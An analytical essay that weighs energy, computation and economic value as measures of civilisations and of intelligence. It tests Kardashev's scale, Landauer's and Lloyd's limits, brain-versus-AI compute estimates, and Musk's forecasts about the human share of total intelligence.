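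The cosmologist John Barrow suggested ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can control. Ćirković lists the levels, which run from objects of the builders' own size (Type I-minus) through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. He places humanity at about the level of genes, with some progress towards molecules. But a civilisation can have a higher ability without all the lower ones. Chemists were making new plastics long before anyone could edit a gene, and engineers built nuclear reactors in the 1940s. Barrow's levels are a useful list of abilities, but they form at best an ordinal scale.

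The futurist Zoltán Galántai proposed ranking civilisations by the size of the disaster they could survive. At his lowest level, a local catastrophe can destroy a civilisation, and at the highest, nothing can. Resilience may be closer to what people hope progress will bring than energy use is. Ćirković objects that astronomers could hardly observe resilience from a distance, and that surviving larger disasters generally requires spreading further through space, which takes more energy anyway.

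Ćirković's defence of Kardashev relies on the same point about observation. Kardashev meant the scale as a practical guide for people searching the sky, and energy use, unlike wisdom, is one of the few things about a distant civilisation that they might detect. Whatever a civilisation does with its energy, it must eventually get rid of the heat, which astronomers can look for with infrared telescopes. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found no sign of a civilisation turning more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat.

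The amount of energy a civilisation can use also limits some of its activities, however clever it is. Accelerating a ship of a million tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10²³ joules, about as much as humanity uses in 700 years or the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Better engines can only reduce the energy wasted beyond this minimum.

These replies justify the scale as a tool for astronomers, but not as a measure of how advanced a civilisation is, because the power available to a civilisation only sets an upper limit on what it can do. A civilisation with little power can't be launching many such ships, but one with a great deal might be launching them or wasting nearly all of its power.

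### What the scale takes from people

Kardashev's levels have human origins. Type I was humanity's own power use in 1964, 4 × 10¹² watts, and Type II is the output of our Sun, which is brighter than most stars in the Galaxy. A civilisation that used all the light of a star a thousandth as bright as the Sun would have a *K* of only 1.76. Nielsen and Ćirković both warn against treating the levels as universal for this reason. But a watt is the same amount of power whether a person, a machine or an alien uses it, so the levels remain definite amounts of power despite their human origins.

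The predictions that often accompany the scale depend much more on people. Another chapter of *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* criticises the assumption that civilisations will go on increasing their power as humanity has done for two centuries. It presents this as only one of several possibilities and describes an alternative from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Lem thought expansion might be a brief phase, because a growing civilisation needs ever more scientists to make the discoveries that further growth requires, and may eventually become too large to coordinate. It might then change its own biology or build an artificial environment instead of spreading through space. Nobody has seen a second civilisation, so there is no evidence about which course is typical.

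The scale therefore remains meaningful once machines surpass people, but only because it measures power use rather than ability. If AI systems took over all of humanity's research and total power use stayed the same, *K* would still be 0.73. It would also be 0.73 if every person died and the machines kept the power stations running at the same output. Differences in energy use between countries don't indicate differences in intelligence either. Icelanders use several times as much energy per person as the Japanese, largely because they have cheap geothermal and hydroelectric power and use much of it to smelt aluminium.

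### A million times civilisation's electricity

Musk often describes the future of AI in terms of the Sun's power. On the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he imagined harnessing a million times the Earth's current electricity use and said that this "would still only be roughly a millionth of the sun's energy output". Phillips accurately reported this claim about an AI's electricity use in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* in April 2026.

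The arithmetic is wrong by a factor of about 110. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 × 10¹² watts. A million times that is 3.4 × 10¹⁸ watts. The Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts.

| Quantity | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | 3.4 × 10¹² W | 1 part in 110 trillion |
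| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| A million times world electricity use | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ W | 1 part in 110 million |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁰ W | 1 part in a million |

Musk seems to have assumed that the world's electricity use is about a trillionth of the Sun's output. Counting all human energy use, not just electricity, would only reduce the error to a factor of 19. Correcting the mistake strengthens his argument, since the Sun could supply far more than he claimed.

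No one could use that much power on the Earth, however. A million times the world's electricity is about 20 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and it would all turn into heat. Kardashev's argument for moving industry into space is even stronger at this scale.

Musk now makes a similar case for putting AI data centres in orbit. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to the limited land for solar panels on Earth and to their output in orbit, which is about five times as high. He added that the need to go to space becomes clear once you think about "what percentage of the sun's power you are harnessing". In June he presented SpaceX's Starship rocket as a way to move up the Kardashev scale, according to *Elon Musk explains why Starship is key to harnessing the Sun's power* (2026). There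 he correctly said that humanity uses less than a trillionth of the Sun's power.

The scale is a poor way to judge such a project. If SpaceX put a terawatt of solar-powered computers into orbit, they would use nearly 30 per cent as much electricity as the whole world does now, but would raise humanity's *K* by only 0.002. Whether they were worth launching would depend on their cost and what people did with them, neither of which affects *K*.

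Musk has also equated a millionth of the Sun's power with more than a million times humanity's intelligence, in a post from 16 June covered by Business Today's *Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power* (2026). This requires a rule for converting watts into intelligence. The simplest rule, that they are proportional, gives different answers depending on which measure of human power use stands for humanity's intelligence. A millionth of the Sun's output is 19 million times all the energy people use, 110 million times their electricity use, and about 2.3 billion times the power of all human brains, at 20 watts each.

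There is also little reason to expect intelligence to grow in proportion to power. If it grows with the logarithm of resources, as Altman has suggested for AI models, then each tenfold increase in power adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from a megawatt to a terawatt would add as much as going from a terawatt to a million terawatts, because both multiply power by a million. Neither rule follows from the Kardashev scale, because *K* depends only on how much power a civilisation uses, not on whether it uses that power for thinking or for heating.

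## Computation as the measure of a civilisation

Measuring a civilisation by its computation instead of its power use leaves out the energy it spends on heating. It also gives brains and computers a common unit, operations per second. Physicists have worked out how much computation a given amount of energy can support.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that computers must use energy whenever they lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output reveals its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

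*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts could therefore pay for erasing at most 7 × 10³³ bits a second.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and computers can in principle avoid erasing anything. Reversible operations such as NOT have no minimum energy requirement, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, correcting the mathematician John von Neumann's speculation in the 1950s that every logical operation must use the amount of energy set by the limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations. Reversible logic is the only way round Landauer's limit, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016),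 and it also needs special circuits, absent from ordinary chips, that recover their energy instead of releasing it as heat.

Today's chips also use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Here, an operation is a simple calculation, such as a multiplication, on two 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses as much energy as erasing 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

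Most of this gap will probably remain as long as engineers build chips as they do now. One multiplication can involve thousands of transistors. Each switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to be reliable, and charging the wires between transistors probably takes more energy than the switching. Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency, give or take a factor of about five. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would reach this ceiling after about 21 more years.

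| Technology | Per joule | Per second, using all of humanity's power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 1.4 × 10¹² operations | 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Estimated ceiling for present chip technology | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations | 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvins | 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits erased | 7 × 10³³ bits erased |

### Limits set by mass

Two other limits depend on a computer's mass rather than its power supply. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that no computer of mass *m* can process more than *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second.

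Lloyd's limit is exactly four times Bremermann's, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for one kilogram. He notes that critics had accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's limit relies on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which shows that a system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total speed, because a thousand logic gates that share the same energy each run a thousand times more slowly.

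Both limits assume that the computer uses all the energy in its mass for computing. One kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and the computer would have to control all of it precisely. In a real laptop, nearly all this energy is locked up in its particles, and the laptop uses billions of electrons to store a single bit.

These limits can't be used to rank civilisations, because they are the same for a kilogram of rock as for a kilogram of brain. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* even treats every physical system as processing information "merely by existing". By that standard, a civilisation could raise its rating by acquiring more matter, whether or not it put that matter to use.

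### Colder computers and Dyson's argument

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so it is a hundredth as large at 3 kelvins as at 300. Refrigerating a computer in a room at 300 kelvins doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because even a perfect refrigerator uses 99 joules to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvins into the room. For the total to fall, the surroundings have to be cold, as they are in deep space.

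Cold computers are also slow, because cold surfaces lose heat slowly. The heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so at 3 kelvins it radiates 100 million times less than at 300. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvins produces only a hundredth as much heat, so a computer of the same size could erase a millionth as many bits per second. A civilisation that moved its computers somewhere cold could therefore do more computation in total with its energy, but less each year.

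In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation with a finite store of energy could think forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. For example, it could use half its remaining energy in each active period, then hibernate until the temperature had halved. The second period would use half as much energy as the first, but each thought would also need half as much, so the civilisation would have as many thoughts as before. The same would be true of every later period, and the energy would never run out. The thoughts would come ever more slowly, but the thinkers would not notice, because everything else about them would slow down too.

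Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which probably defeats the plan. Dyson accepted that acceleration changes everything. If the acceleration continues for ever, the temperature will never fall below roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. At that temperature, a joule would be enough to erase about 10⁵³ bits. That number is enormous but finite, so a finite store of energy would eventually run out.

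A different objection is that reversible computing may make hibernation unnecessary. If thinking doesn't require erasing information, a civilisation could in principle think without limit at any temperature. But a mind with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually repeat itself unless its memory kept growing. Real machines also make errors, and correcting them usually requires erasing information.

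The amount of computation a civilisation can do depends not only on its energy but also on the temperature of its computers, the design of their circuits and how long it is willing to wait. Landauer's limit therefore doesn't give a single amount of computation for a given number of watts.

### How much computing a brain does

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but estimates of how much it computes are far less certain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does.

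The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up what the brain's parts do. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, a 10,000-fold range.

A second method takes a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. The third uses Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which suggests an upper bound if every operation erases at least one bit. The fourth uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

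Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent. These are estimates of what would suffice with the right software, not counts of what the brain does. The brain may not perform anything like a computer's operations, and a better program might do the same work with fewer operations.

At 20 watts each, the brains of 8.2 billion people use 164 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the power humanity uses. Their combined computation comes to between 8 × 10²² and 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second.

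### How much computing AI has

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on how fast they can process 8-bit numbers. By that measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so all 20 million could perform about 4 × 10²² a second.

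The total at the end of 2026 is probably about 50 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that manufacturers added about 13 million that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, manufacturers added about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, or 10²³ operations a second.

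Figures for AI's electricity use are also estimates. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full speed would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networks and other equipment. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) put AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, similar to New York State's peak demand.

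Data on individual sites give a similar figure. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. In September 2026, 86 tracked sites held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the 99 sites hold about half, AI has roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity. Data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so AI would draw 24 to 32 gigawatts on average, a little under 1 per cent of the world's electricity.

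| System | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 20 W |
| All human brains | 8 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁶ | 164 GW |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4 × 10²² | About 30 GW at full speed |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 10²³ | About 40 GW of capacity |

AI still uses much less power than all human brains combined, and the power figures are much more certain than the estimates of operations. AI already performs more operations than humanity if the lowest estimate for the brain is right, but thousands of times fewer if the highest is.

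Even for chips, rated operations are an imperfect guide to useful work. A processor often sits idle while data arrives from memory, so faster memory can help more than a faster processor. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the rated speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

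### Why operations are not intelligence

A computer can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions. It can get the same answer by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result, which takes three operations, including the addition that produces 1,000,001. Someone who measured intelligence by the number of operations would rate the first method more than 300,000 times as highly, although the second shows more understanding of the problem.

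AI developers make similar savings. AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, won a leading competition in 2012 and helped start the current wave of AI. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019, new methods let developers train a program to the same accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computation. A laboratory that adopted these methods and changed nothing else would have fallen on the scale by improving its technology, like the town that switched to LED lamps.

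Savings like these rarely lower the total, because companies use them for larger models. Ostrovsky notes that AI's energy use keeps growing even though the energy needed for a given level of ability is falling rapidly. The number of operations therefore understates progress in AI when methods improve, and overstates the achievement of a company that wastes its chips.

Brains also do much besides reasoning. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Large areas of the cortex process vision, and other parts regulate breathing, temperature and sleep. The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during mental arithmetic. The fraction of its computation that goes to reasoning is hard to estimate, but the total is clearly a poor guide to how much reasoning it does. An African elephant has about three times as many nerve cells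 as a person, nearly all of them in its cerebellum.

Comparing a person's education with an AI model's training shows that total computation is a poor measure of intelligence. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model in a chart that Our World in Data published in December 2026. By Carlsmith's range, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²² to 10²⁶ operations in its first thirty years, so Astra's training took about 10 to 100,000 times as many. Astra knows more facts than any thirty-year-old and is far better at mathematics, but that ratio does not measure how much more intelligent it is.

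The number of operations a machine can perform per second limits how much a given program can do in a given time. If a program needs 10¹⁵ operations to answer a question, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second can answer at most a thousand questions a second. This limit is useful for planning data centres, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

### Achievement per unit of energy

If counting energy or operations rewards waste, one remedy is to divide achievement by the energy spent. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes doing this with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Winchell argues that machines already pass the original test, so the judge needs more information.

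Winchell's game has a liar, a truth-teller and an interrogator, who questions both players and has to say which is the liar. A machine plays the liar. The interrogator also sees how much energy each player used on every answer, measured by an imaginary device called a psychoergometer. Winchell made no measurements and says such a device is impossible in practice, though he thinks one that measured part of the energy might work. He doesn't want society to replace people wherever machines are more efficient, and stresses that the value of human contact can't be reduced to energy.

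The game tests whether a machine's energy use resembles a person's, not how efficient the machine is. An interrogator could identify a machine that uses far less energy than a person as easily as one that uses far more, so a very efficient machine would have to waste energy to pass. The original game also has a human reference point that machines can overshoot, since a machine that multiplies too quickly gives itself away.

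A direct comparison of energy per answer would avoid this problem. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to write an equally good answer. The person's energy depends on what is included:

| Energy counted for the person | Power | Ten-minute answer | Time to use 0.6 watt-hours |
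|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 20 W | 3.3 Wh | 108 seconds |
| Whole body | About 100 W | 17 Wh | 22 seconds |
| Humanity's energy use per person | 2,400 W | 400 Wh | 0.9 seconds |

The chatbot is more efficient on all three counts. For a question that a person can answer in five seconds, such as what they had for breakfast, the person is more efficient if only the brain or body counts. For Winchell's example of adding 34,957 and 70,764, which he supposes takes a person about 30 seconds, a pocket calculator is far more efficient than both. By this measure, machines are already more efficient at some kinds of work, but no person or machine is the most efficient at everything. AI agents use much more energy than chatbots and would need a separate comparison.

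The table leaves out the energy needed to raise and educate a person, although its figure for the chatbot includes development. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans would in a year. Raising 200 Americans to the age of 20 takes the same amount. Experiments and failed attempts typically take several times as much computing as the final run. But developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost and spread the energy used in training over millions of users, whereas each person has to learn separately.

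Comparing the hardware instead of the answers does not settle whether the brain or the H100 is more efficient. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ operations a second, it performs 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about a third of the H100's figure. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would be about 3,500 times as efficient as the chip. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers therefore depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right.

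Energy efficiency also matters less to employers than it may seem. Even if a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, matching it with H100s would take about 70 kilowatts, which costs $7 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industrial price that Ho and colleagues use. Over five years, the electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip.

Any fault in the measure of achievement also distorts the ratio of achievement to energy. Suppose one system correctly answers only the easier half of an exam, scoring 50 per cent with 1 watt-hour, and another scores 100 per cent with 3. The first gets 50 points per watt-hour and the second gets 33, although the first may be unable to answer the harder questions with any amount of energy. If only the harder half counted, the second would rank higher, with 17 points per watt-hour to the first's zero.

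A better method is to fix the task and compare the energy each system needs to complete it. If one system translates a contract accurately using 2 watt-hours and another needs 4, the first is twice as efficient at that task. This holds whether a human translator would use 100 watt-hours or could not do the job at all.

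## The human share of total intelligence

Elon Musk's best-known forecast is about the human share of intelligence. That share is much harder to define than a share of power or computation, which come in amounts that can be divided between people and machines.

### What Musk has forecast

According to Axios, Elon Musk spoke at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles on 6 May 2024. A Euronews report carried by Nordot quotes him as predicting there that "the percentage of intelligence that is biological" would one day fall below 1 per cent. He also said that the percentage was shrinking every month and that biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop".

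Musk's later forecasts are more specific. In 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would be "smarter than all humans combined" around 2029 or 2030, quoted in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. In a 2026 post on X, reported in MITSMR Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, he wrote that "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years." He repeated the forecast to The Economist in July. The Hungarian daily Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) explains that humanity's intelligence here includes its knowledge, behaviour and culture.

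By the autumn the numbers were much larger. In an interview broadcast on 20 October, Musk discussed digital intelligence totalling a million times biological intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that on a Tablet magazine podcast on 1 December, he put the machine total at possibly millions of times the biological one. He also said that even trillions of people could not compete, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*.

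If intelligence can be added up, these forecasts imply very different human shares. People would have half of the total if machine intelligence equalled human intelligence, and 0.0001 per cent if it were a million times as large. Musk has also said that AI is getting "ten times better per year". If the two were equal in 2030 and machine intelligence then grew at that rate, the human share would fall to 9 per cent in 2031, just under 1 per cent in 2032 and one part in a million in 2036.

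"Smarter than all humans combined" can also mean that AI would win a contest against everyone working together, which requires no unit of intelligence. Nobody can organise such a contest in general, but famous unsolved problems come close. When AI disproved the general Jacobian conjecture, it outdid every mathematician who had tried in 87 years, though most people never tried. The headline of Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) doesn't mention a total, so a reader could take it to mean the intelligence of a single person.

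One user of X replied to Musk's post that the total intelligence of mammals may also exceed that of people: "Possibly true but meaningless." People are mammals, so the mammal total is larger if any other mammal has any intelligence. The comparison is harder if people are left out. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, with brains about a third as heavy as ours, so they have as much brain tissue as 500 million people. Yet all those cattle together could not run a village, so the user is right that a sum can be large without giving its holders any new ability. The sum is still meaningful once somebody specifies what to add, such as grams of brain.

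### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Dividing intelligence between people and machines would require an attribute that both have, a scale with a true zero, amounts that can be added across holders, and a rule for counting the holders. People and language models find different questions hard, which is evidence against a common attribute. Even if they did share one, it might not be a quantity.

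An attribute is quantitative only if its larger amounts consist of smaller ones. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, explains how researchers can test this. Suppose a listener judges that the step in loudness from sound A to sound B equals the step from D to E, and that the step from B to C equals the step from E to F. If differences in loudness add, the step from A to C must equal the step from D to F. If the listener consistently judged otherwise, that would be evidence that differences in loudness don't add.

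Michell accuses psychologists of never running such tests on intelligence. Charles Spearman, who proposed the g factor, tested how many abilities explain people's scores, but not whether those abilities are quantities. Michell blames S. S. Stevens for defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, a definition that any marking scheme meets. Of 44 textbooks Michell found in a Belgian university library, 39 defined measurement this way, and none gave the definition used in physics, where measuring means finding the ratio of an amount to a unit.

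Alfred Binet made a similar point about his own intelligence test, which he said "does not permit the measure of the intelligence" but ranks different kinds of intelligence (quoted in Michell, 2012, *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*). Michell compares this to ranking prisons by security. One prison may add a higher wall, the next a camera system and the next better-trained guards. Each is more secure than the last, but the steps between them have no common unit. Mathematical ability may be similar, if pupils progress from arithmetic to algebra by learning new methods rather than by gaining more of the same thing.

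Brock applied Michell's argument to AI on 2 December 2026. He criticises, among others, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extended the line to artificial general intelligence. Brock objects that school grades are changes that children go through in order, not distances along one line.

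Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) give the best reply to Michell in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They concede that many psychologists just add up right answers and call the total a measurement. But modern test theory relies on models that make predictions, and researchers regularly reject those that fail. In the simplest of these models, the Rasch model, the odds that someone answers a question correctly equal the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty.

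For example, if Anna has odds of 4 to 1 of answering an easy question correctly and even odds on a hard one, the hard question is four times as difficult. If Ben has even odds on the easy question, his odds on the hard one should be 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance. If people like Ben succeed 40 per cent of the time, the model is wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that this doesn't test the hypothesis that ability is a quantity in isolation, because the model could also fail for other reasons, such as a badly worded question. They answer that scientists can never test any hypothesis in isolation.

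Michell replies that an attribute with no unit could also produce answers that fit such models. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in a review of Michell's work that a direct test would require, among other things, a way to identify people's general ability without using their test scores.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that psychologists can test their models and that a good model is evidence for more than a ranking. But the Rasch model still gives no definite shares of total ability. If the easy question has a difficulty of 1, Anna's ability is 4 and Ben's is 1, so Anna has 80 per cent of their combined ability. Researchers often write the same model with logarithms, as ability minus difficulty. This version predicts exactly the same answers, but Anna's ability is now 1.39 and Ben's is 0, so Anna has 100 per cent.

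Even if intelligence is a quantity, it may be like temperature or density, which, as Michell notes, need not add up when objects combine. Musk's forecast requires intelligence to add up, as mass does.

### Adding one mind to another

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. They voted on each move, with a day to decide and advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game.

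Kasparov's rating was 2,851. If the average member of the team had a rating of 1,500, Elo's formula gives Kasparov odds of about 2,400 to 1 against that player. If we treat these odds as amounts of chess ability, 50,000 such players together have about the same ability as 21 Kasparovs, so the team should have been a heavy favourite. If the team had been only as strong as its average member, Kasparov would have won easily.

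One game isn't enough to measure the team's strength precisely, but it was clearly far above the average member's and probably well below the sum of its members' strengths. The team's strength also depended on how it organised itself. Many members followed the published analysis of one adviser, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, and discussed it in online forums. Fifty thousand people voting without talking to each other would surely have played worse.

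How abilities combine also depends on the task. If ten mathematicians each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof and try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), close to the sum of their individual chances. If they all think alike, it stays at 1 per cent. If a task is a series of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, adding people can make success less likely. No single total for the group predicts all of these results.

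The problem is worse under Altman's rule, from his essay *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of its resources. In base 10, a system with 10,000 units of resources has an intelligence of 4. Splitting those resources equally among ten systems gives each an intelligence of 3, for a total of 30, which is seven and a half times as much.

Changing the unit of resources can reverse this result. If we count in thousands of units, the single system has 10 and an intelligence of 1, while the ten smaller systems each have 1 and an intelligence of 0.

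| How 10,000 units are divided | Total, counting single units | Total, counting thousands |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 4 | 1 |
| Ten systems of 1,000 | 30 | 0 |
| A thousand systems of 10 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

Altman offered the rule to describe how a model improves with more resources, and it may well be useful for that. He did not offer it as a way to add up the intelligence of different models. Anyone who accepts it as a measure of intelligence cannot use it to calculate a share, because the total depends on an arbitrary unit.

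### One mind or a million

Even if we could add up intelligence, we would still have to decide how many machines to count. A company can run a million copies of one model at once, each with the same parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) but a different conversation. The copies could be one mind having a million conversations or a million separate minds that are alike.

For some purposes, copies of a model count separately, since a million copies can help a million customers at once, just as a million employees can. But a million copies hold little more knowledge than one, just as a million copies of an encyclopedia can serve more readers but contain no more facts. If humanity's intelligence includes its knowledge and culture, as Népszava explains Musk's claim, counting every copy of a model exaggerates the machine total. Counting every person exaggerates the human total in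 the same way, because billions of people know many of the same things.

The number of copies also depends on how the operator arranges the work. The same chips can run a hundred conversations slowly or fewer conversations faster. A copy that works ten times as fast may produce as much as ten slower copies, but it counts as one. Most people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a machine can work all of them. Converting speed and hours into an equivalent number of people avoids these difficulties, but the result measures the amount of work done rather than the number of minds.

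If every running copy of an AI model counts as one mind, equal to one person, operators would need to run about 812 billion copies to reduce the share held by 8.2 billion people to 1 per cent. If all copies of a model count as a single mind, adding chips to run more copies would not lower the human share, and developers would need to build about 812 billion different models.

### How far the answers diverge

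Since nobody can measure total intelligence, we can only calculate the human share of something that stands in for it. The table does this for several stand-ins, using the earlier estimates for brains and AI chips and some assumptions:

- A running copy takes eight chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and handles 100 conversations at once.
- People earn about $60 trillion a year from work, and customers pay AI companies $500 billion.
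- In an invented laboratory, people work 4,000 hours a week, and AI does work that would take them another 12,000.
- In an invented economy, people do 1 task in 100 and charge $100 for it, while machines do the other 99 for 10 cents each.

| Stand-in for intelligence | People | Machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of brains and AI data centres | 164 GW | About 30 GW | 85% |
| Operations per second, lowest brain estimate | 8 × 10²² | 10²³ | 44% |
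| Operations per second, highest brain estimate | 8 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 99.99% |
| People and running copies | 8.2 billion | 6 million | 99.9% |
| People and simultaneous conversations | 8.2 billion | 600 million | 93% |
| Market value of a year's work | $60 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 99% |
| Research effort in the invented laboratory | 4,000 hours | 12,000 hours | 25% |
| Tasks in the invented economy, by number | 1 | 99 | 1% |
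| Tasks in the invented economy, by price | $100 | $9.90 | 91% |

The two rows for the invented economy describe the same work. Machines do nearly all of it when we count tasks, while people still do nearly all of it when we count money, and both counts are correct.

Using a stand-in also lets us put a checkable date on Musk's forecast. The number of AI chips grew about 2.65-fold in 2026, according to the earlier extrapolation. If that pace continued, the human share of operations would fall below 1 per cent in about 2031 on the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, and in about 2040 on the highest. For the human share of power to fall that far, AI would have to use 16 terawatts, nearly five times the world's present electricity use. His forecast could therefore come true at least a decade earlier when measured by operations than when measured by power, and it might never come true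 by power.

### The defence from prices

Economists often add unlike things. A country's output includes apples, haircuts and heart operations, which have no common physical unit, so statisticians add them up by price. A $40 haircut counts 80 times as much as a 50-cent apple, but this doesn't mean it contains 80 times as much of some substance. The total is still useful for setting taxes and comparing years, and it lets us calculate farming's share of output.

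We could define the human share of intelligence in the same way, as people's share of the value of all mental work. This avoids Michell's objection because it doesn't assume that intelligence is a quantity. It also avoids the problem of counting minds, since customers pay for the work however many copies of an AI did it.

Brock describes reports of a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that counted artificial general intelligence as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That may be a reasonable condition in a contract, because accountants can check profits, but a company could make that much from a product that nobody would call intelligent.

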